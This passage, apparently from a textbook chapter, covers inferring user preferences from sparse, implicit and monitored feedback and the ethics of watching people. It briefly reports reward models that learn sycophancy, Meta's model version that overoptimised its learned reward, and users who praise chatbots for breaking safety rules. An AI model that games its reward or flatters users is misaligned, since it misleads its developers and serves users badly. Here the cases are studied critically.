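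The method that attains this rate fits a model to every possible set of k features. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 features from 100, and the number soon becomes unmanageable for larger problems. A practical alternative is to fit one model with a penalty proportional to the size of each feature's weight, which pushes the weights of weak features to exactly zero. Yao and colleagues show that this does almost as well if the features are not too strongly correlated in the data. In a real town they often are, since quiet roads also tend to be narrow, leafy and slow. The error they measure is also an average over the comparisons already made, so even when it is low, the model may still be wrong about roads unlike those in the record.

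Sparsity is also not enough when the record is very short. With ten trips, 10.5/n is still about one, so the assistant would have to narrow down the 100 features some other way, such as by asking people which ones matter to them. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) found, with simulated users, that this helped most when there were few examples and few features mattered.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, combine this kind of assumption with pooling. They use many people's choices to learn a handful of base reward functions, and then describe each new user as a weighted mix:

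user's reward = λ₁ × (base reward 1) + λ₂ × (base reward 2) + …

Only the weights λ differ from person to person, and 10 to 20 answers are enough to estimate them. With simulated users, five answers were enough for the method to beat a standard reward model. Real users preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement.

Suppose a driver avoids one bridge because of an accident there. If no mix of base rewards distinguishes that bridge from others, the model cannot learn the aversion from further answers. They will only move the weights towards the closest preference the model can represent. Many different sets of base rewards also fit the pooled choices equally well, so the base rewards have no fixed meaning. A designer should therefore be cautious about labelling one of them "comfort" and telling the driver how much comfort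 they want.

Results for such mixtures vary. On PRISM, a related method called LoRe scored 63.0% in a comparison by Cai and colleagues, below the shared model, while Shenfeld and colleagues report large gains for their own method. Part of the difference may be that Shenfeld's team chose questions to be informative about each user, whereas Cai's team used comparisons people had already made.

Assumptions about how rewards change over time can also help choose among the many reward functions that fit the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) assumes that a person's rewards change rarely. Working backwards from the end of the record, its algorithm uses one constant reward function to explain as long a period as possible before allowing a change. If a driver's route shifts in September, the algorithm would look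 for a single change of taste at that point. This gives the explanation with the fewest changes, which may not be the true one, since the start of the school term could have changed the traffic and not the driver's taste.

### Transfer from related tasks

The driver may have a longer record in another activity, such as cycling. Suppose they took quiet roads on 32 of 40 rides. If the designer counts each ride as a quarter of a car trip, the rides amount to ten trips, eight of them quiet, which gives the Beta(8,2) prior again. This prior has the advantage of being based on the driver's own behaviour rather than that of strangers. But if the driver cycles on quiet roads for safety and drives on fast ones, the assistant will again need more than ten car trips to find out. The weight of a quarter is a guess, and the few car trips on record are poor evidence for correcting it.

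Meta-learning, which trains a system to learn from small records, replaces some of this guesswork. Cai and colleagues treat each user as a separate task. Their system starts with the same weights for every user and adjusts them using a small part of that user's choices. It then tests the adjusted weights on the rest of the choices and changes the shared starting weights so that the next adjustment will work better. For a new user, the system needs only a few examples and one quick adjustment.

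The gains are small. The best version predicted 65.3% of choices on PRISM, against 64.4% for the shared model. With the older features that most of the rival methods used, it reached 64.9%, so almost half of the improvement came from better features. In a second dataset of preferences between summaries, with 100 training examples per user, the best version scored 69.6% and the shared model 67.8%. The most useful result for a designer is that fitting each user's weights separately, without meta-learning, reduced accuracy on PRISM to 63.1%, which is worse than treating everyone as the same person.

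*PerSPL* (2026) instead looks for more data from the same user. It takes responses that the user never compared with an alternative, predicts how the user would have compared them with one, and trains on those predictions. This can help when there are few real comparisons, but training on an early mistake may reinforce it. The method also uses more of the person's record, which matters when data are scarce for privacy reasons.

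### Combining kinds of evidence

A driver does more than pick routes. Reward-rational choice, the framework by Jeon and colleagues that treats corrections and instructions as choices, also gives a rule for combining them. If the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward is known, the assistant multiplies their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind. With two hypotheses, this means adding log-odds:

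- three quiet trips at β = 0.2 contribute 0.6
- cancelling a suggested main road, at β = 0.5, contributes 0.5
- answering "quiet" to a direct question, at β = 2, contributes 2.

The total is 3.1, or 96% confidence, compared with 65% from the trips alone. On these assumed values, one answer provides as much evidence as ten trips, without revealing anything about where the driver went.

Jeon and colleagues point out that the kind of feedback a person chooses to give is also evidence of their preferences. If a driver switches navigation off when they could have dragged the route onto another road, they probably dislike more than one turn. The same reasoning helps interpret instructions. Staying in the garage would satisfy the instruction "avoid the ring road", but a driver who wanted to stay at home would have said so.

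The independence condition is easy to violate. If roadworks closed the main road that week, the closure explains all three trips and the cancelled suggestion, so the assistant has counted one cause four times. Combining kinds of evidence also adds assumptions, since each kind needs its own β and its own list of options. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

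It is also hard to say in general which kind of evidence is best. In their experiments, the robot learned most from demonstrations at the start, and comparisons became more useful later. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best kind depends on how error-prone the person is. A careless person giving a demonstration can pick any possible path and will often pick one that reveals little, while a well-designed comparison offers only two options, both informative.

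### Traces people leave in their surroundings

A robot can sometimes infer people's preferences without a record of their actions. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, note that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. Suppose a robot finds an intact vase in the middle of a room that Alice has crossed ten times. If someone indifferent to vases had a 50% chance of walking through it on each crossing, the vase would survive all ten crossings only about once in 1,000 times. Its survival is therefore strong evidence that Alice wants it intact.

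Their algorithm generalises this. For each candidate reward function, it works out the pasts that could have led to the state the robot observes and how likely Alice would have been to produce them. It then favours the reward functions that make the observed state probable. In small simulated worlds, the robot learned to walk around the vase although its instructions did not mention the vase. It inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked, and carried on picking them. It also learned to put a fresh battery in a toy train. A robot using a rival method that penalised every change never picked an apple, and in one test it broke the train to keep it in the same position.

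The method failed when the vase stood far from any path Alice would have taken. An indifferent person would have left it intact too, so the robot could not infer that Alice cared about the vase, and it walked through it. The robot did better when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then considered pasts in which the vase would have been in her way.

The results also depend on how long the robot assumes Alice has been there. If it assumes too short a time, almost any goal could explain what it finds. If it assumes too long a time, the unbroken vase becomes even stronger evidence, but the two apples start to suggest that she hardly cares for apples. Shah and colleagues also gave the algorithm a full description of how each world works and a hand-written list of relevant features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both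 with learned models and got a simulated robot to reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of it being performed well.

For a route planner, the equivalent evidence might be a toll tag on the windscreen or a list of saved places. Using such traces avoids months of tracking the driver, though a saved place can itself be sensitive, such as a clinic. The traces may also come from someone else who uses the car. And people want some things that they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. Because people did not put it there, the algorithm would not infer that they want it.

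### People who are seldom observed

Most of these remedies work best for people who resemble those already in the data. The driver described earlier takes the quiet road on only 20% of trips, in a city where the average is 80%. The assistant needs more than ten trips to stop suggesting quiet roads, so if the driver gives up after six, the suggestions never improve. Such departures also make the assistant's starting estimates worse for new drivers with unusual tastes. Suppose 80% of drivers take the quiet road on 90% of trips and the rest on 40%, for an average of 80%. If half of the second group leave, the average among the remaining drivers rises to 84%, which is further from the preferences of a new driver who rarely takes quiet roads.

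The two reviewers in Stanford's course slides show the same loop. The postdoc gets worse suggestions from the reviewing assistant, uses it less and supplies even less data. In the slides' illustrative model, a 10% advantage for one group grows to 40% after 15 rounds. This requires quality to rise more than proportionally with data. Statistical precision, however, rises only with the square root of the number of observations. If quality did the same and use stayed proportional to quality, the 10% lead would shrink to about 5% after one round. The gap is more likely to widen where people abandon a service once its quality falls below what they will tolerate, so a designer should measure how sharply use drops when suggestions get worse.

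The slides recommend collecting a minimum amount of data from each group, though this reduces overall efficiency. With passive monitoring, this would mean paying the closest attention to the people who currently benefit least from the system. Cai and colleagues instead give more weight in training to users whose preferences the model predicts badly, which requires no extra data. On PRISM, this raised overall accuracy from 64.5% to 64.8%, and accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users from 37.5% to 37.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

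A score of 38% for the bottom tenth of users is below the 50% expected from coin tosses, but it doesn't prove that the model predicts poorly for a minority, because a user with few test choices can land in the bottom tenth by bad luck. If every user's true accuracy were 65% and each had ten test choices, the unluckiest tenth would average about 37%. To find out whether a minority is badly served, an evaluator has to define the group by something other than its test score, such as its members' earlier choices.

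### What to report

An estimate from a few observations should come with two intervals, one with the borrowed information and one without, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on that information. For the driver with 7 quiet trips in 10, the interval from the trips alone is 38% to 90%. Adding the Beta(8,2) prior gives an estimate of 75% and an interval of 54% to 91%. Only the second interval excludes 50%, which would mean indifference, so the claim that this driver prefers quiet roads rests partly on what other drivers do.

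The report should also describe the choice model by giving the value of β and its source, the options the driver was assumed to have, and whether the analysis treated trips as independent. Repeating the calculation with a lower β takes little work and shows whether the conclusion still holds.

An evaluation should report accuracy separately for people unlike the majority, with an uncertainty interval. If an assistant correctly predicts the choices of 14 out of 20 such drivers, the interval runs from 47% to 86%, which is too wide to show whether the assistant predicts their choices as well as everyone else's.

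## Reading the sparse feedback that users of AI systems leave

Popular chatbots have millions of users, but only 1–3% of them give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites *DRIFT* (2025) for this figure, which is only a rough guide because *DRIFT* proposes a way to train language models on conversations with dissatisfied users and is not a survey of how often people rate answers. The share of answers that get a rating may be far smaller than the share of users who give one. If 2% of users rate answers and each of them rates one in 50, only one answer in 2,500 gets a rating.

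The State of Indiana's *Ask Indiana AI Chatbot Feedback Analysis* lists 94 responses, about eight of them junk, between June 2024 and May 2026, or about four a month. About 41% were positive, 46% negative and only 13% neutral. Users may really be this divided about the chatbot, or people with mild opinions may not have bothered to respond.

Chang and colleagues cite evidence that frequent requests for ratings make users less satisfied. Search engines avoid this problem by learning from clicks, but chatbot users seldom click on links. Developers have therefore turned to other implicit feedback, such as whether people copy an answer, complain about it or keep talking.

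### Why silence is not dislike

Suppose the route assistant sends a driver to work by the back streets, then shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the driver presses neither. The driver may have enjoyed the trip, or may have hated it but been late for a meeting. If the assistant counts a missing response as dislike, it will rate almost every route it suggests as bad.

Ignoring the silent drivers can also mislead the assistant. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 drivers like their route. If 1.5% of the satisfied drivers and 3% of the dissatisfied ones rate it, the assistant receives 90 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down, so only 43% of the ratings are positive. If the two response rates were swapped, 75% would be positive, although the drivers' opinions would be the same. This is *selection bias*, error caused by systematic differences between the behaviour a system records and the behaviour it doesn't.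 Adding a million drivers with the same mix of opinions and the same response rates would not change either percentage.

Copying is even harder to interpret, because users have no way to record that they chose not to copy an answer. The data contain some successes, where users copied the answer, and many other answers that users may or may not have liked.

### How ImplicitRM works

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a correction called ImplicitRM. Its purpose is to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response and then helps to train another model. It starts from the equation

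Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user liked the response and 0 if not. T is 1 if the user was ready to act on a response they liked, for example by copying it, and 0 if not. Y is 1 if the user copied it. The system observes only Y, and the two hidden quantities divide responses into four groups:

| Group | Liked (Y*) | Ready to act (T) | Copied (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked and ready to act | 1 | 1 | 1 |
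| Disliked but ready to act | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Liked but not ready to act | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disliked and not ready to act | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone in the second group copies good answers and left this one alone because it was bad. Someone in the third group was satisfied and simply moved on. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Two small neural networks, attached to a language model, read the request and the response. One estimates p, the probability that the user liked the response, and the other estimates q, the probability that the user was ready to act.
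2. If the user copied the response, it belongs to the first group with certainty. Otherwise, the method spreads it over the other three groups in proportion to (1 − p)q, p(1 − q) and (1 − p)(1 − q).
3. The method adds up the groups in which the user liked the response. This gives ℓ, the estimated probability of liking in the light of what the user did.
4. It adjusts the first network to reduce the average of −[ℓ log p + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p)], the usual penalty for wrong yes-or-no predictions. An uncopied response with a 43% chance of being liked counts as 43% of a liked example and 57% of a disliked one. The second network learns about readiness to act in the same way.

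Wang and colleagues prove that this objective is *unbiased*, meaning that on average it equals the one they would compute if they knew every user's true opinion. The theorem requires the estimated group probabilities to equal the true ones. This is demanding because the true probabilities depend on how often people like responses and how often they act, both of which the method has to learn. The proof also assumes that liking and readiness to act are independent for any given request and response. This assumption does little harm, since readiness to act doesn't affect the feedback the system receives when the user dislikes the response.

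### What copy rates leave open

Suppose users like 60% of both a chatbot's factual answers and its conversational replies. They copy half of the factual answers they like, perhaps to paste into a document, but only 5% of the conversational replies they like. They therefore copy 30% of all factual answers and 3% of all conversational replies. Someone who treated every uncopied response as disliked would conclude that factual answers are liked ten times as often.

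With the correct values of p and q, ImplicitRM fixes this. It works out that users liked 43% of the uncopied factual answers and 59% of the uncopied chat replies, and adding the copied ones brings both totals back to 60%. But the log contains only the copy rates, and many other pairs of values explain the 3% equally well:

| Assumed share of chat replies liked | Assumed share of liked replies copied | Copy rate | Share liked after ImplicitRM's update |
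|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| 17% | 17% | 3% | 17% |
| 60% | 5% | 3% | 60% |
| 100% | 3% | 3% | 100% |

In every row, the update returns the value it started from. However large the log, the data determine only the product of liking and acting, just as route choices determine only the product of β and utility.

The result can therefore depend on where training starts. A simplified version of the method keeps one estimate of liking and one of acting for each type of response, all starting at 50%. Because it treats liking and acting the same way, repeated updates give both equal values, which puts liking at 55% for factual answers and 17% for chat replies. The real networks process the text and generalise between similar responses, which may favour one explanation over another, but that preference would come from the networks' design rather than from the users.

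Settling the matter requires an outside assumption. Many earlier methods for learning from positive and unlabelled examples assume that people act on every kind of liked response at the same rate, which here would again make factual answers seem ten times as popular. A designer who knew from another source that people copy about 5% of the chat replies they like could divide 3% by 5% to get the correct answer. The designer could get the 5% figure by asking a small sample of users whether they liked the reply.

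### Tests with simulated silence

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of rated responses, where it predicted the true ratings better than 15 other methods. On one of them, UltraFeedback, it explained 52% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 48% for the best rival and 15% for treating every unlabelled response as disliked.

However, Wang and colleagues simulated the implicit feedback in these tests by hiding some of the explicit ratings in the datasets. They made the chance that a user acts depend only on whether the rating was good or bad, then hid or revealed liked responses at random until the desired share was visible. A liked factual answer was therefore as likely to be visible as a liked chat reply. The tests show that the method can cope with missing positive feedback, but they leave out the difference between types of response that made the copying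 example difficult.

Feedback was also more plentiful than it is likely to be in practice. The team varied the share of liked responses that led to an action but never set it below 10%, twice the 5% assumed for chat replies above. ImplicitRM also treats every copy as a sign of approval, though a driver might take a screenshot of an absurd route to amuse a friend. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misclicks and similar noise remain a problem for later work.

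### User signals in Meta's chatbots

Meta has tried to learn from real reactions at a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to increase engagement, or measured use of a service. They trained models to predict whether a user would respond to each message by continuing the conversation within ten minutes, sending a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or writing a comment. Only the models for continuing the conversation and for thumbs-up performed reliably enough to use. In a small study, the results from both largely agreed with those from a reward model that had learned from trained annotators' judgements.

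Even these two were unsuitable as direct targets for training. Nie and colleagues found four biases:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it when a concrete answer arrives. The thumbs-up model therefore favours long answers over questions.
- **Ending bias.** Users often press thumbs-up as a conversation closes, when messages are full of thanks and good wishes. The model learns to reward flattery, and Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.
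- **Uneven ratios.** The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict reactions well by recognising the use, without judging the reply.
- **Confounding context.** The models give too much weight to how happy the user already seemed and too little to the latest reply.

The first bias is particularly awkward for a system meant to learn what people want, because clarifying questions are one of the best ways to find out. An assistant trained on thumbs-up alone might stop asking drivers whether they are in a hurry. The uneven ratios are another form of the copying problem. If drivers rate routes more generously on holiday than on the way to work, the assistant may conclude that coastal roads are better than city streets.

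The twelfth version of Meta's model is an example of what can happen when training optimises a learned reward too hard. The team measured *breadth*, roughly how regularly people used the characters, and *depth*, the amount of use among those who used them. Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. Version 12 left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%. Yet a reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time. For successful versions, that figure was usually between 50% and 65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations inside the company, scored version 12's replies higher only 43.7% of the time. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

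Nie and colleagues concluded that training had produced replies that the first reward model overrated. They now treat a gap between the two reward models as a warning, and aim for a win rate of about 60% and no more than 65%. They use the predictions of user reactions only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies when picking examples for later training. They give version 12's failure and the four biases as reasons for this restriction, though their results do not separate the effect of the predictions from other causes of the failure.

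Meta's evidence is stronger than a simulation's because the team tested each of the eight versions that followed the public launch, including the twelfth, on real users. But the tests measured use of the service, and people may have used a version more because it served them better or just because it was harder to stop using.

### Learning from follow-up messages

People who never press a feedback button often type another message, which may explain what was wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. Some conversations came from a website where people compare chatbots, and the rest came from a free chatbot whose users had agreed to share their logs. Users gave feedback in 43 of 74 second messages from the first source and 30 of 34 from the second. Most of the feedback was negative, and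 praise was rare. Users rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake, supplied a correction or asked for missing information.

Follow-up messages contain far more feedback than the buttons collect, but a satisfied user who leaves after one answer sends no follow-up, and neither does someone who gives up. Finding the feedback automatically is also difficult. When Liu and colleagues asked a language model to find it in full conversations, the model identified only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

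Praise can also reward bad behaviour. Requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, and on the comparison website many came from people who tried to get a chatbot to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. A system trained to repeat whatever users praised would learn to comply with such requests.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They gave a stronger language model the original request, the unsatisfactory answer and the user's complaint, and asked it for a better answer. As a control, the same model answered the request without seeing the complaint. They then trained two smaller models on each set of new answers, separately for each of the two log sources, which gave four comparisons.

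On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, training on the answers informed by complaints gave higher scores in three of the four comparisons. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more detailed, it gave lower scores in all four, with the largest fall from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which helps with vague requests but distracts it from detailed ones. For example, an assistant that has learned to guess which route a driver wants when he types only "work" could annoy a driver who has specified every turn.

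### Whether the evaluations miss the benefit

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback had been useful but the evaluations had failed to detect it. They took strong answers to 500 difficult questions and planted errors in them, for example by reversing a condition in code. Two language models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with and without a message explaining the mistake. The message raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one.

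They also had a third language model choose between the two revised answers. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the planted error, this judge should always have chosen it. It did so 81% of the time for the smaller model but only 55% for the larger one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback tended to change style more than content, and they suspect that style affects the judge's choices. Since language models also scored both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, those scores may have understated the value of complaints. This could explain the WildBench results, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not repeat the training that produced them.

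Their evidence from real conversations is weaker. Feedback raised the share of issues resolved in these conversations from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But nobody knew the correct answers, so the test counted an issue as resolved if the new answer addressed the user's complaint. A model that has read the complaint has an advantage in this test, even when the complaint is mistaken. Human checks also agreed poorly with the automatic scoring of real conversations, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

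The planted errors do help show how much each kind of feedback helps. In a smaller set of tests, a message that explained how to fix the error raised the smaller model's success rate by 32 percentage points. A message that only identified the problem raised it by 17 points, and one that said only that there was a problem raised it by 10. A thumbs-down is like the last of these, because the assistant learns that the route was bad but not whether the driver minded the traffic, the hills or the toll.

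Before testing real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed about half of the feedback they had found because it reflected one user's taste, such as a complaint that a requested pasta recipe should be vegan. This filtering makes sense for improving a chatbot that serves everyone, but a designer who wants to learn one person's preferences would want to keep those messages.

### When people thank a system that has failed

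Politeness makes follow-up messages harder to interpret. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) reported simulations of a small language model that shopped online for users by day and trained each night on its apparent successes. The model's score for how well its purchases matched new requests began at 13 out of 100. When it trained only on attempts that had really succeeded, the score reached about 62 within a week and stayed there.

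Kongsilp then had a separate model judge from the users' reactions which attempts had succeeded. Some of the simulated users, as people often do, thanked the shopper warmly after it had bought nothing. In three of five runs, the score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night of training, which in each case had included one to three failures that ended with polite thanks.

A revised judge first checked whether the message gave a clear verdict on the result, and ignored the message if it did not. It mistook 1% of polite complaints and farewells for success, down from 16%, but it also recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. This strict filtering kept most failures out but left few examples to learn from. After two weeks, four of five new runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 from training on real successes. By day 60, the runs had fallen to the level of a model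 that judged its own work.

Even reading users' reactions perfectly would not help when the users are badly informed. In a second set of tests, simulated customers asked for changes to bookings and orders but could not see whether the changes had gone through. The judge interpreted their messages correctly, yet in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. Similarly, a driver who praises the assistant for a quick trip along the main road may not know that the back streets were empty and would have been quicker.

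The exact rates depend on the simulation. Kongsilp designed the shopping users and decided how often they would be polite, and the model was so small that it mostly learned just to complete a purchase. The customers in the second set of tests came from an existing benchmark, so that result depends less on Kongsilp's choices. Together the tests suggest that a reaction can be trusted only if the person gave a clear verdict and was able to see the result.

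### Mouse movements and gaze

Someone who types nothing may still scroll, pause and reread. Chang and colleagues collected 1,336 tasks from 59 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The workers chose a topic, asked at least three questions about it and said which answers they preferred. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

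The main analysis used 695 comparisons between two answers shown side by side. A reward model given only the text predicted the worker's preference 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that used mouse movements and gaze reached 64%. Mouse data without gaze gave 63%, and gaze without mouse data gave 61%. Workers tended to spend longer on answers they liked and to read more of them. Mouse data was most useful for long answers, because people had to move the pointer into the text to scroll.

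The 64% is probably too high. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features by training a model on all of the data, and then ran cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The test comparisons had therefore already influenced which features the model used. The same type of model scored 60.7% with every feature included, which reduces the gain over text from about nine percentage points to about five. The 95% interval around 60.7% runs from roughly 57% to 64%, and it should be wider, because 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks and comparisons by the same person are not independent. Selecting features separately within each round of cross-validation would give a fairer figure, which might lie between 60.7% and 64%.

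A second weakness is that the recordings include workers marking their preferred answer. The preference questions appeared beneath the answers on the same page, and recording continued while workers responded. Some of the features exclude an estimate of this time, but others cover the whole recording. A worwho has already decided may glance back at the winning answer while marking it, and the model could learn to detect that glance. Ordinary users do not mark their preferences, so this clue would be missing when a company used the model. Repeating the analysis without the features that cover the whole recording would show how much they matter.

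Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and had another model score the results out of ten. Predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12, and predictions that used mouse data but not gaze raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze made the predictions more accurate but cut the improvement to 0.19. The workers' stated preferences raised the score by only 0.11, but this comparison is uneven because the training method could give extra weight to confident predictions and the workers had not said how confident they were. A predictor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its predictions will improve a model trained on them.

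For the route assistant, the equivalent would be a phone camera that timed how long the driver looked at each route on the screen. The workers in the study had consented to the recording, but Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track people who have not. Anyone deciding whether such recording is acceptable can expect a gain in accuracy closer to five percentage points than nine.

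## Deciding how closely people may be watched

A gain of five percentage points in accuracy is not enough to decide whether a company may track people's eyes and mouse movements. A driver could accept that figure and still object to the camera. The right remedy depends on the reason for the objection. For example, a clearer consent screen does not help a passenger who never saw it, and an employee who worries about being watched by their employer needs something other than encryption.

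### Moral objections to monitoring

Companies usually justify monitoring by pointing to consent, but people often agree without understanding what they are agreeing to or being free to refuse. A driver who taps "allow" on a location prompt can hardly predict what a year of trips will reveal, because that only becomes clear once someone analyses them. An employee who would lose a job by refusing has little choice. Defenders of monitoring can answer that people validly agree to things they only partly understand. A patient who knows little anatomy can still consent to surgery, provided the surgeon has explained the main risks and the patient could say no. This argument works for a driver who knows that the record will include visits to a clinic and who can switch it off and keep the maps, but not for someone who would lose their job or the whole service by refusing.

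People can also share information willingly in one setting and be wronged when it turns up in another. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, calls her account of this *contextual integrity*. A flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which it takes place. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, lists the five features that determine whether it does. Here they are for a driver's trip to a clinic:

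| Feature | Planning the trip | Selling the record |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The driver | The route-planning company |
| Subject | The driver | The driver |
| Recipient | The route-planning company | An insurer |
| Type of information | A trip to a clinic | A trip to a clinic |
| Transmission principle (the rule on further use) | Use it to find a route | Use it to set a premium |

Both columns contain the same facts about the driver, yet most people would accept the first flow and resent the second. On Nissenbaum's account, the sale can violate the driver's privacy even if the driver ticked a box that allowed it. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes two real examples from workplaces. In one, a college administrator read papers that students had uploaded for their writing teacher. In the other, an investigation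 by three American universities found that common workplace monitoring programs passed workers' names and email addresses to hundreds of data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it.

Critics of contextual integrity point out that established norms can be bad. A norm that family matters stay private has often protected violent husbands. Nissenbaum answers that existing norms deserve a presumption in their favour, which a new practice can overcome by better serving the purposes of the setting. Using trip records to steer drivers around traffic easily passes this test, but selling them to insurers does not. Cases with no established norm are harder. Nobody has settled whether a navigation app may keep last year's trips, so a designer can use the framework to identify what needs justifying, but not to decide whether it is justified.

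Another objection is that observing people can reveal facts they never shared in any setting. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) analysed the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 volunteers. A model given the Likes of one gay man and one straight man could tell which was which 88% of the time, although fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay. Someone who avoided disclosing their sexuality could therefore still reveal it through their taste in music and television.

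A blanket ban on such inferences would go too far, since people constantly draw them about each other and some of them help. A route planner, for example, might suggest step-free entrances to a driver who always parks beside a ramp. But a friend who guesses correctly knows one person, usually reveals the guess, and can be asked to keep quiet, while a company can make the same guess about millions of people, none of whom will know there is anything to correct. There is therefore still a case for limiting inference to what the service needs, and for telling people what the system has inferred.

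Monitoring also gives the observer power over the observed, even if the observer never uses it. Employees who know that a manager could look up their every pause have reason to be careful around him or her. ABC News describes a pharmacist, Lannie Duong, whose employer timed her calls and appointments and asked in evaluations why she took so long with each patient. She often worked through interpreters with patients who spoke little English. Wilneida Negrón of the labour nonprofit Coworker told the Associated Press that employers tend to try the most intrusive tools on the workers with the least bargaining power.

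Doctors and accountants also hold power over the people whose secrets they know, and most of us accept it because professional duties and courts restrain them. A society could restrain companies that monitor people in the same way, while letting them continue to collect data. This argument is serious, but it depends on restraints that the people being monitored can check and enforce. An employer's promise not to use the data in appraisals is of little use to staff who cannot see how it makes them.

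Finally, monitoring one person records others. A driver's trips include the passenger dropped at a friend's house every Thursday, who never agreed to be monitored. According to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*, dozens of consumers accuse Meta of secretly storing private videos from its smart glasses to train AI, and they have added claims on behalf of bystanders who never agreed to be recorded. Recording bystanders is harder to defend when the record is searchable and permanent than when it is a diary kept in a drawer. No one can live among other people without collecting information about them, and a rule that required every bystander's consent would forbid even diaries and holiday photographs. But a designer can often avoid the problem by not storing whatever concerns other people.

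### The harm of not knowing what people want

A common reply to all of these objections is that a system ignorant of people's wishes harms them too. For example, an assistant might send a driver who has panic attacks on motorways onto one every morning. A designer who refuses to collect data is still responsible for such harm. It falls mainly on drivers with unusual tastes, because a default based on other people's trips serves them badly.

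The reply is right that declining to monitor is a choice that harms people. But that is a reason to find out what people want, and monitoring is only one way to do so. The driver with panic attacks, for example, could explain the problem in five seconds. Monitoring is also subject to the inversion problem, as when the smart pantry in *Aggregation* mistakes someone's habit of eating Doritos for a preference.

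The two harms also differ in how easily people can undo them. A driver can ignore a bad suggestion and complain about it, but nobody can make an employer forget a diagnosis. The appeal to ignorance is therefore strongest when a wrong guess would do serious damage and the person can't easily correct it, and neither is true of a choice between a 20-minute road and a 25-minute one.

### How observation changes behaviour

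There is good evidence that people often behave differently when someone is watching. This is another weakness of the appeal to ignorance, which assumes that their behaviour stays the same.

Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in June 2013 created a natural experiment. For *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney collected 32 months of page views for 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associated with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs. Views had been rising before the disclosures, then dropped suddenly by between 20% and 30%, depending on the analysis, and kept falling. Views of articles on other subjects showed no comparable change. For *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker studied 282 search terms in 11 countries and found that, after the disclosures, people searched less for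 terms that independent raters thought might get a user into trouble with the US government.

Neither study could randomly assign people to learn about the surveillance, so some of the decline may have had other causes, such as fading interest in a news story. The comparison articles make that less likely. Searches also fell most where discovery seemed most dangerous, which a general loss of interest would not explain. Reading about al-Qaeda is legal, and nearly everyone who does it is just curious, so most of the people who stopped had done nothing wrong.

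*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied an American car insurer that offered drivers a possible discount if they let a device record their driving for a short period. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who accepted became about 30% safer while the device was recording, judging by their accident claims. An analyst who used the recordings to learn how Americans drive would therefore overestimate their safety, because the recorded drivers were more careful than average and drove more carefully than usual while recorded.

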